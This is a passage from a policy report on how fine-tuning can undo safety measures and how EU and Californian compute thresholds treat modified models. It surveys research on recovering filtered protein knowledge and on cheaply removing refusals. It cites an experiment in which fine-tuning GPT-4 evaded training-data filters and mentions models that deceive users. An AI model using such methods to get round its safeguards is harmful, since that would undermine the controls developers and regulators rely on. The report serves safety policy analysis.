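The largest protein model needed more fine-tuning than O'Brien and colleagues tried, both in tokens and as a share of pretraining, though the numbers are only roughly comparable because a token of protein isn't equivalent to a token of English. But much of the disagreement is about which standard to use. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with weaker safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues asked whether an attacker could afford to undo the filtering.

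The choice of test probably explains another large part of the difference. The fastest recovery in the table came from a text model, so genetic data can't be the only reason a filter fails quickly. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their model predicted medical papers, which can improve as a model learns the papers' style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts. The two studies' models also differed in size and amount of pretraining, so the test may not explain the whole difference.

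Recovery also depends on how closely the fine-tuning material and the remaining pretraining data resemble what the developer removed. Evo 2 improved quickly on close relatives of the viruses in its fine-tuning data and barely improved on some distant ones. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families, and the other viruses in the pretraining data did little to make up for the loss. An attacker would therefore need data close to the intended target, which a developer or government might be able to restrict.

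The kind of data may have its own effect, but the evidence for this is weaker. Related genetic sequences share many patterns, so a few examples can teach a model about the rest of the group. Textbook facts often have to be learned separately, and knowing one laboratory result may not help with the next. But a language model can also learn from explanations that connect many facts, which DNA sequences don't provide.

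### What would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would compare pairs of models, one pretrained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, with the same design, number of parameters and amount of pretraining. The filter would remove the same share of the data for each pair, and every model would get the same amount of fine-tuning and equal effort to find good training settings. Researchers could then change one thing at a time.

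They could start with a text model and a harmless subject such as medicine, recording prediction error and factual accuracy at each stage of fine-tuning. If the error returned to normal long before the model could answer questions, the choice of test would explain much of the disagreement. They could then keep the test fixed and change only how closely the fine-tuning material resembled it. Only after that would it make sense to compare text with DNA, using the share of the original gap that fine-tuning had closed:

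share recovered = (score after − score before) / (unfiltered twin's score − score before)

The twin should get the same fine-tuning, and a result from Maiwald and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They fine-tuned their largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only proteins that the filter had allowed. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so most of the apparent recovery was general improvement at the task. The gap between the two fine-tuned models was still 0.091, compared with about 0.116 before fine-tuning, a reduction of only about 22%.

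The experiment would also need to test design, because prediction data can't show whether a fine-tuned model could design something that works. Researchers could test this safely with harmless proteins. They would remove one protein family from pretraining, restore it through fine-tuning, and check in a laboratory whether the model's new designs function as well as those of an otherwise identical model pretrained on unfiltered data.

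## How do laws and compute thresholds treat fine-tuning?

Undoing the filtering of the protein models cost at most about $80. A person who spent that much on fine-tuning a language model would normally stay far below the compute thresholds in EU and Californian law. Under EU guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. California counts fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to developers that have used that much compute themselves. Under either approach, several companies can together use a large amount of compute without any of them becoming responsible for the total.

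### Two thresholds in EU law

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is the company or person that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act defines these models by their ability to do a wide range of tasks, without a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

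The threshold is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, but it is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold might be.

The Act itself sets the other threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and so poses systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier fine-tuning example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so it would be general-purpose but not presumed to pose systemic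 risk.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to produce the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The provider of any model that poses systemic risk must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

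The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the 10²⁵ threshold, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the new text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The bigger change for model providers came on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

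### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

The Act's introductory notes mention that someone can fine-tune a model into a new one, but nothing in the Act fixes the point at which this happens. The Commission's answer is that a downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to judge, the Commission added an indicator:

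compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The European Commission set the threshold as a proportion of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. For a single pass over the data, a modifier exceeds the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. A small fine-tune uses at most about 1% of the original compute, so the threshold is always at least 33 times higher.

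The original model's training compute may be secret, however. If the modifier can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't.

These fallback values are usually much stricter than the ordinary rule. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.5% of the original training compute. Even a small fine-tune could cross the lower threshold if it used more than about 79 billion tokens. Many developers of open-weight models publish parameter and training-token counts, which are enough to estimate the original training compute.

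A modifier that exceeds the compute threshold has limited duties if the original model doesn't pose systemic risk. Its documentation only has to describe the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary only have to cover the data used for it. If the original model does pose systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of testing, risk and security duties.

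The rule applies only to parties other than the original provider. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however extensive it is. The added compute counts toward the same model's total, and the provider's duties continue for as long as the model is in use.

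### Three cases

The cases below range from a small fine-tune to a modification that uses more compute than the original training. The second is the German medical training described earlier, in which researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on another 9.5 billion tokens after its original 18 trillion. The third has the same proportions as Cursor's Composer 2, whose base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. C stands for the compute used to train that base.

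| Modification | Original training | Modification compute | One-third line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, 100 million tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 50,000 times below |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 9.5 billion tokens | 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 630 times below |
| Model whose maker supplied three quarters of the compute | C | 3C | C/3 | 9 times above |

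The maker of the first fine-tune would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold, which would cost between $3 million and $12 million at the prices assumed earlier.

The medical project did substantial continued pretraining, but its compute would be about 1/80 of even the strict fallback threshold. Its makers would need to train on 6 trillion tokens to become providers, which is probably far more German medical text than exists.

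In the third case, the maker becomes a provider if the model is still general-purpose and goes on the EU market. A model that mainly writes code can qualify as general-purpose, because the Commission counts code as text. The Commission includes the compute behind any existing weights in a model's cumulative total, so the maker would presumably have to count the base developer's training as well as its own. That would bring the total to 4C, which exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP if the base took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

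None of these results is close enough to the threshold for measurement error to matter. The guidelines allow estimates of training compute to be off by as much as 30%, which could make a modification near the threshold very hard to classify.

### What goes into the total?

Providers should generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities if the model has systemic risk or they are deciding whether it does. In other cases, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The difference could be large for reinforcement learning, because it is debatable whether generating attempts contributes "directly" to the updates.

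Suppose a company used three times the base model's compute on reinforcement learning, and 89% of that went to generating attempts, as in the run described earlier. If all of it counts, the modification used nine times the one-third threshold. If only the training steps count, it used 0.33 times the base model's compute, almost exactly the threshold. Composer 2 also had continued pretraining, all of which would count, but for other models, whether the compute for generating attempts counts could determine whether the company is a provider.

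Distillation also gets favourable treatment, because the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count. The compute used to generate the teacher's answers, including those the developer discarded, does count towards the cumulative total unless the answers are publicly accessible. But this is usually small. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generated the 100 million tokens in the first case, that would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about half as much as the fine-tune itself. Distillation was one of the clearer ways to extend what a model can do, so the compute count may badly understate its effect.

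### An earlier draft would have caught more

The Commission first proposed a much lower threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the April 2025 draft would have made a modifier a provider if the modification took more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 7 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the final rule. Some ordinary continued pretraining projects would have exceeded the draft threshold.

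The draft also had a cumulative test for modifications to models that didn't pose systemic risk. If the original training and the modification together passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The final rule for modifiers has no such test. For example, if a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is modified using another 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.15 × 10²⁵, so the draft would have covered the modifier. Under the final rule, the modifier normally wouldn't become a provider, because the modification used only 28% as much compute as the original training.

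Dropping the cumulative test made sense because, if the original model had used 99% of the compute threshold, anyone who added slightly more than 1% would have taken on duties meant for the largest AI companies. The final version avoids this, but it leaves such a model above the threshold with nobody clearly responsible for the duties that normally follow.

The one-third rule is an indicator, so the Commission could still argue that a smaller modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. It could also designate the model. However, its *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional, and a company that had relied on the one-third figure would have a reasonable complaint. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

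### California counts fine-tuning, but whose?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification "the developer applies" (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company therefore can't keep its own model below the threshold by calling the last part of its training fine-tuning.

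The law's definition of a frontier developer is narrower. It covers a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much compute to train it. On the most natural reading, a company that downloads a frontier model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²⁰ of its own doesn't become a frontier developer, because it has supplied only a tiny part of the compute.

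Most of the duties also depend on revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents.

A developer's own fine-tuning can trigger a new report even after the model has passed 10²⁶ operations, because the reporting duty also applies to a "substantially modified" version. Large developers must explain in their published plan how they decide when a modification is substantial. This gives them considerable discretion, but outsiders can see the criteria.

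The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the bill that became New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The bill's standard of liability was narrower than California's, according to the paper, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Under such a standard, a developer could more easily argue that it wasn't responsible for harm caused by a stranger's fine-tune.

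California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have had a new state body set the fine-tuning figure from 2027.

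SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, while the EU's is one third of the original model's training compute. The SB 1047 threshold was 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but only 3% for one trained with 10²⁷. It would therefore have caught more modifications of the largest models than the EU's threshold, and those are probably the models where a mistake would matter most. But it would not have covered fine-tuning of any model originally trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, even if fine-tuning brought the total well above that.

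### Getting past a threshold in stages

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could exploit such gaps. Suppose a company has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the company continues training the old one on general data and argues that each stage is a separate, smaller piece of work. The final model may be as capable as the one it would have trained from scratch.

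A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but was unclear about fine-tuning. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's cumulative count and SB 53 both close the simplest loophole, in which one company does all the training. They do less when training passes between companies.

Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and three other companies then improve it in turn, each adding 1.8 × 10²⁴. The final model's total training compute is 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But each modification uses only 30% as much compute as the original training, and an even smaller share of the total for any later version, so none of the three companies exceeds the one-third threshold.

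If a single company made all three modifications, they would add up to 90% of the original training. The guidelines don't specify whether to add such modifications together. The Commission could reasonably treat them as one, especially if the company had planned them that way, but a company acting in good faith might release three updates over two years without planning them together.

Developers can't exploit this loophole with cheap fine-tunes. Raising the 70-billion-parameter model's training compute from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 88,000 fine-tunes of 100 million tokens each. The loophole matters for companies that can spend millions of dollars on training.

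SB 53 has a similar gap. If a model is trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned with another 2.5 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, but whether the model exceeds the law's 10²⁶ threshold depends on who does the fine-tuning.

| Rule | The original developer fine-tunes it | Another company fine-tunes it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | All compute counts towards the same model | Modification is 31% of the original, so normally no new provider |
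| SB 53 | Developer has used more than 10²⁶ and is covered | Total is above 10²⁶, but neither company has used that much |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Apparently not covered, because the original was below 10²⁶ | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal | Fine-tuning counts, so the total is above 10²⁶ | Fine-tuning counts, so the total is above 10²⁶ |

In the EU, the original developer would already have the full set of duties, because 8 × 10²⁵ is well above the 10²⁵ threshold. Under SB 53, when another company does the fine-tuning, there is a frontier model but, on the most natural reading, no frontier developer. Related companies might be able to exploit this by dividing the work, because SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but has no similar rule for their compute.

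### Would a 15% rule close the gap?

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning compute towards the threshold only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They reject counting all of it because fine-tuning is so common that a regulator could not keep track. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

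They get the 15% from a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as pretraining compute rises. They treat a 2% fall in loss as the smallest that researchers could reliably detect, given the normal variation between runs. If loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.15, the necessary increase is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

This is a sensible way to find when additional general training makes a measurable difference, but it works less well for specialised training. Airbnb's fine-tune, for example, made its model far better at one task with probably well under 1% of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions and cite a training method that greatly improved performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. Their rule is meant to detect disguised retraining, and a low-compute fine-tune for a dangerous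 purpose would fall outside it.

Adding modifications together would catch the three companies in the example above if the total includes work by different companies. The proposal doesn't specify whether it does, or which company would then be responsible. If the last company to modify the model is responsible, a firm that adds 1% could again become responsible for everyone else's training. A minimum contribution for each company would avoid that, but companies could then stay just below it. Regulators would also need a reliable record of which models each model was built from, which they could probably get for a few hundred large modifications but not for every model on Hugging Face.

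The proposal also affects fewer models than it claims. It claims to bring models trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations within the American threshold of 10²⁶, but adding 15% to that compute gives only about 1.7 × 10²⁵. Only a model that had already used at least 8.7 × 10²⁵ operations could pass 10²⁶ with 15% more, and a model trained with less would need a larger percentage increase.

For distillation, they recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold. A student trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations might then count as if it had used as much as 2 × 10²⁶. A few months later, the Commission instead left the teacher's training out of the count. They also recommend an allowance of 20 to 76% for models made by adding parameters to an existing one, as the makers of SteuerLLM did. Such adjustments would track capability better than raw compute, but the right figure varies so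 much between projects that companies would have good grounds to dispute it.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders could check. If a federal law adopts its own definition, the department must follow it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. One useful change would be to specify whose compute counts when one company fine-tunes another's model.

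## At which stage of development should safeguards act?

The question of whose compute counts matters only if the law should focus on training compute at all. People who expect fine-tuning to add little want legal duties to fall on whoever trains the base model, while those who worry about cheap modifications want duties to reach people who change or use it afterwards. The evidence doesn't favour relying on training compute alone, but it mostly favours holding base-model developers responsible, including for what others could do with their models, because only they can keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading in the first place.

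### Two arguments about responsibility

The case for putting duties on base-model developers rests on three claims:

- A model's dangerous abilities come mostly from the training of its base model.
- Small fine-tunes add little to those abilities.
- Few companies can train the most capable base models, and those companies can afford to test them.

If all this is true, a government can deal with most of the danger by watching a handful of companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends this approach partly because it burdens few firms, each of which does such training only once or twice a year. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that later enhancements can improve a model a great deal, but doubt that they could raise it to the level of models pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute.

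The opposing case also rests on three claims:

- Cheap changes can make a model much more dangerous.
- Many people can make them.
- The amount of compute doesn't show which changes are dangerous.

Duties must therefore reach later stages of development. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that if the rules cover only the original developer, someone else can undo the safeguards they required. The number of people able to do so is growing quickly. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues admit that verified cases of harm from modified models are scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

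These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A fine-tune that ends a model's refusals can make it much more useful to an attacker without adding any ability, so both sides can be right about the same model. Thousands of people can modify a model, which is a reason to worry about modifications but also makes duties on those people hard to enforce.

### Which claims hold in which fields?

The evidence for focusing safeguards on base models is strongest in cybersecurity. Specialised training added almost nothing to gpt-oss's capability there, while newer open-weight models have brought much larger gains. In medicine too, a better general model often helped more than medical training did.

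In biology, how much a small fine-tune adds depends largely on what the base model has already learned. Most of the gain for gpt-oss came from ending refusals and adding web browsing. But when developers had left a subject out of pretraining, a small fine-tune sometimes restored the lost performance, at least on tests of prediction. The claim that small fine-tunes add little is therefore weakest for models whose pretraining data was filtered for safety.

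It also fails for some narrow tasks. Airbnb's small fine-tune turned a poor content classifier into one that matched the best general models. A narrow harmful task with plenty of good examples might respond similarly, and broad tests of biology or hacking could easily miss the improvement. The gain on German tax law was clear but modest.

In coding, further training can produce large gains, but Cursor used a lot of compute to get them. A company that can afford that much compute resembles a base-model developer much more than a hobbyist, and a compute threshold would probably cover it.

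In every field, the amount of compute used to fine-tune a model doesn't reveal whether the change is dangerous. It takes very little training to remove a model's refusals, while a much larger run on tax law or Cantonese adds nothing a regulator needs to worry about.

### Four points of action

Safeguards could act on the pretraining data, the decision to release the weights, the developer's own fine-tuning service, or access and use after deployment.

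| Point of action | Who could act | What it would catch | What it would miss | Control over downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Base-model developer | Dangerous facts that are rare in ordinary text | General skills, and facts that someone supplies later | Lasts until someone trains the material back in |
| Testing and release | Developer, outside testers, government | Abilities that strong fine-tuning and tools can bring out | Abilities that need data or methods the testers lack | Ends once the developer releases the weights |
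| Fine-tuning service | Company that runs the service | Openly hazardous training data and suspicious customers | Disguised data | None |
| Access and use | Hosting companies, businesses, courts | Misuse of a hosted model, whatever the source of its ability | Private use on someone's own hardware | None |

### Choosing the pretraining data

Filtering training data takes developers few resources, and its effect is present in every copy of the weights. It would probably help much less in cybersecurity than in biology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing one.

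Filtering training data makes the model less useful to honest specialists in the filtered subject. A vaccine researcher would get a model that is weaker in virology, and would have to put the missing papers in the prompt or train the model on them.

The main objection to filtering is that an attacker can do the same, perhaps for less than $100. Supporters can reply that the right data for the most dangerous subjects may be much harder to get than chips. That difficulty could well stop a novice, but there is no good evidence that it would stop a well-informed group.

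Filtering one model's training data may also achieve little if another model has the missing knowledge. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a developer with a powerful model that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it. Together, the two models could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone.

### Testing and the decision to release

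Developers lose all control over an open-weight model once they release it. Williams and colleagues want the law to make developers consider how others might modify a model, work out which modifications would be too dangerous, and add safeguards where they can. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend that testers fine-tune the model and give it tools to bring out its full ability. They would repeat the tests periodically, since testing every minor version would be impractical.

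This kind of testing would catch a model that is safe only because it refuses, as well as abilities that a competent fine-tuner could bring out. But if the results are bad enough for the developer to keep the weights private, specialists in unrelated fields would lose access to the model too. For example, a hospital that has to run models on its own hardware could not use a helpful medical model because of what the same model could do in a virology laboratory.

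Williams and colleagues raise the objection that no developer can predict every modification, but testers don't need to. If a skilled, well-funded team can't make the model dangerous, most weaker teams using similar methods will fail too. This reply works better for skills than for knowledge, because an attacker may have data that the testers never saw.

It also matters who decides on safeguards. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments. It wants binding outside standards. Government control also has problems if the standard is secret or vague. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. In July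 2026, a voluntary federal testing framework was reportedly close to completion, but it was still unclear which models would count as frontier models (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

### Fine-tuning services run by the developer

A company that keeps its weights private can still let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Williams and colleagues list several controls the law could require. The company could check customers' identities and records, look for chemical, biological or nuclear content in their training data, and withdraw access if a customer's fine-tune damages the safeguards. It could also test its own model to a stricter standard, leaving a buffer for the changes customers are likely to make.

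They also suggest extra checks on any fine-tune that uses more than, say, 10% of the original training compute. This would be a poor way to catch the cheap modifications that worry them. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 1.5 trillion tokens, which is 15,000 times the size of a 100-million-token fine-tune.

Checking the data isn't enough either. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, and the training-data filters didn't flag it. In another, fine-tuning on harmless datasets accidentally weakened models' safeguards. A company should therefore test the fine-tuned model as well as check the data used to train it.

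These controls would cause delays for ordinary customers and reduce their privacy. A security firm might have to explain why it needs to train a model on software flaws, and an investment firm like Bridgewater might have to let the provider inspect its most valuable data. Williams and colleagues warn that monitoring could become widespread surveillance if companies have to keep records for long periods.

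The main objection to controls on a fine-tuning service is that they cannot reach open-weight models, which anyone with something to hide will download instead. The controls are still useful because the best closed models are still some months ahead in cybersecurity, and it helps to keep attackers away from them. The company running the service can also shut down a fine-tuned model if problems appear later, which nobody can do with a downloaded one.

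### Access and use after deployment

Laws based on training compute regulate developers but do little to determine who may use their models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access, assigned using thresholds and tests that developers already apply. For example, a verified virologist might get answers that an anonymous user wouldn't. Such a system would cover abilities that come from prompts, search or other tools, which a control on fine-tuning would miss.

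Specialists would have to prove who they are, and some would lose access through error or because they work outside a recognised institution. Rules on use can also cover much more than lawmakers intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs or services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

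Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, is more optimistic about rules on use. He considers it broadly feasible to regulate AI applications domestically, but much less feasible to regulate development at the global frontier. Limiting access checks to a few dangerous functions, such as detailed help with pathogens, would be a reasonable response to the worry about burdens, since it would leave ordinary business alone.

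None of this controls weights that people have already downloaded. A person running a model at home needs no account, and no company sees the requests. Criminal law still applies to what that person does, and a court can award damages, but usually only after harm has occurred. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as a model that deceives its users, arise in training, and users can do little to detect them.

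### Compute as a first filter

Release decisions and access tiers depend on knowing which models deserve close attention. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best first filter. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Because each of these relationships is imprecise, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

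Training compute is a practical trigger for safeguards. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is still time to secure the weights against theft. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Developers also can't easily cut compute without making the model worse, whereas they could train a model to do badly on a particular test.

Heim and Koessler would use the compute threshold only to decide which developers must notify the government, test their models and take a few precautions. The test results would then determine any stricter measures, and a developer whose model turned out to be harmless could drop the precautions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats compute as most useful for an initial selection.

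They recommend counting only pretraining compute because the formulas linking compute to performance describe pretraining, fine-tuning uses comparatively little compute, and measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. The second reason is weaker now. In 2024, they knew of no language model whose fine-tuning had used more than about 14% of its pretraining compute, but Cursor later fine-tuned a model with about three times the compute used to pretrain it. It now makes sense to count a developer's own post-training, as the EU and California do. Measuring every version is still impractical when thousands of other people modify the model.

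### How large should the safety margin be?

Heim and Koessler deal with enhancements by lowering the threshold instead of adding up the compute behind each one. They suggest a safety margin of "an order of magnitude or so" for future improvements. The calculation is simple:

threshold = C / G

C is the training compute at which a model without enhancements would reach a worrying level of ability, and G is the compute-equivalent gain from the enhancements. If C is 10²⁵ FLOP and enhancements are worth five times more compute, the threshold should be

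10²⁵ / 5 = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then reach the worrying level after enhancement, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would miss it. The costs in the table are based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, which covers only the chips for a single successful run.

| Gain from enhancements | Threshold in FLOP | Cost of training a model at the threshold |
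|---|---|---|
| None (1×) | 10²⁵ | $7 million |
| 2× | 5 × 10²⁴ | $3.5 million |
| 5× | 2 × 10²⁴ | $1.4 million |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | $700,000 |
| 20× | 5 × 10²³ | $350,000 |
| 100× | 10²³ | $70,000 |

A larger margin therefore brings in much smaller developers. With a gain of 100, the threshold would fall to the figure that the EU uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so nearly every general-purpose model would count as a systemic risk. Even without a margin, a 10²⁵ threshold has critics. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objecting that a draft bill using that figure would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This objection is serious if crossing the threshold brings audits and heavy fines, but much weaker if developers only have to notify the government and run some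 tests.

The formula can also count the same gain twice. It works if 10²⁵ is the level at which a model would be worrying without enhancements. But if regulators chose 10²⁵ by looking at finished products such as ChatGPT, the figure already accounts for the enhancements available then. Heim and Koessler think regulators should set the threshold this way, and their margin covers only later progress. If the typical gain then rose from fivefold to tenfold, the threshold should halve to 5 × 10²⁴, but the formula would lower it to 10²⁴.

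No single margin can fit every field. Most older medical models gained nothing measurable, which would leave the threshold at 10²⁵. The estimated gain on programming puzzles was more than 22-fold, which would put the threshold below 5 × 10²³. Regulators using the medical figure would miss models with dangerous programming skills, while the programming figure would burden many developers whose models had little to gain. A margin also helps little when a developer has filtered a subject out of the training data, because the model's compute is then a poor guide to how quickly it could learn the missing material.

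Specialised biological models need separate treatment. Heim and Koessler report that tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more for them. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler weren't sure this threshold made sense, because there was little evidence linking compute to ability in these tools and a low threshold could cover a great many laboratories.

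### Defining the frontier by capability

Some critics want to replace the compute threshold. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the threshold was meant for a handful. Distillation can also produce a capable model that stays below the threshold. The think tank wants Congress to have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

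*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a definition of this kind, counting a model or system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A fine-tuned model would qualify on its results, however little compute the fine-tune took. But the paper acknowledges that a specialised system could be dangerous and still score poorly on general tests. The threshold also rises as the best models improve, so a model dangerous enough to regulate this year will stop qualifying once it falls more than a year behind, even though it will be just as dangerous.

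Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capability triggers give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Heim and Koessler add that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, that small changes in a prompt can alter the result, and that nobody can test a model before it exists. These are good reasons to keep a simpler trigger for the duty to test, but they don't count against using the test results afterwards.

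### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company, for example one that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The company would have to report regularly on new dangerous abilities in any of its models, and before any major decision likely to add one. Nobody would need to decide whether a fine-tune had created a new model, because the duties would cover everything the company does.

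This approach deals well with a company's own fine-tuning. It also avoids some questions about which compute to count, such as that used for failed runs or for generating synthetic training data. Companies might split up to stay below the limit, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat businesses under common control as one.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that general company-level thresholds could miss small but influential developers, such as DeepSeek, and could also cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version largely avoids the second problem because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI, but it handles small developers much less well. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier,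 other than investing heavily in defences.

Lawmakers can combine the two kinds of trigger, as California does by basing its main duties on both compute and revenue. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would set tiers of duties based on developer size, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

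### Counting more compute, or judging the modification

Besides their 15% rule for fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider the compute a model uses to answer questions. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more of this compute than the most efficient amount can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could sometimes match one trained with 10²⁶, without any fine-tuning.

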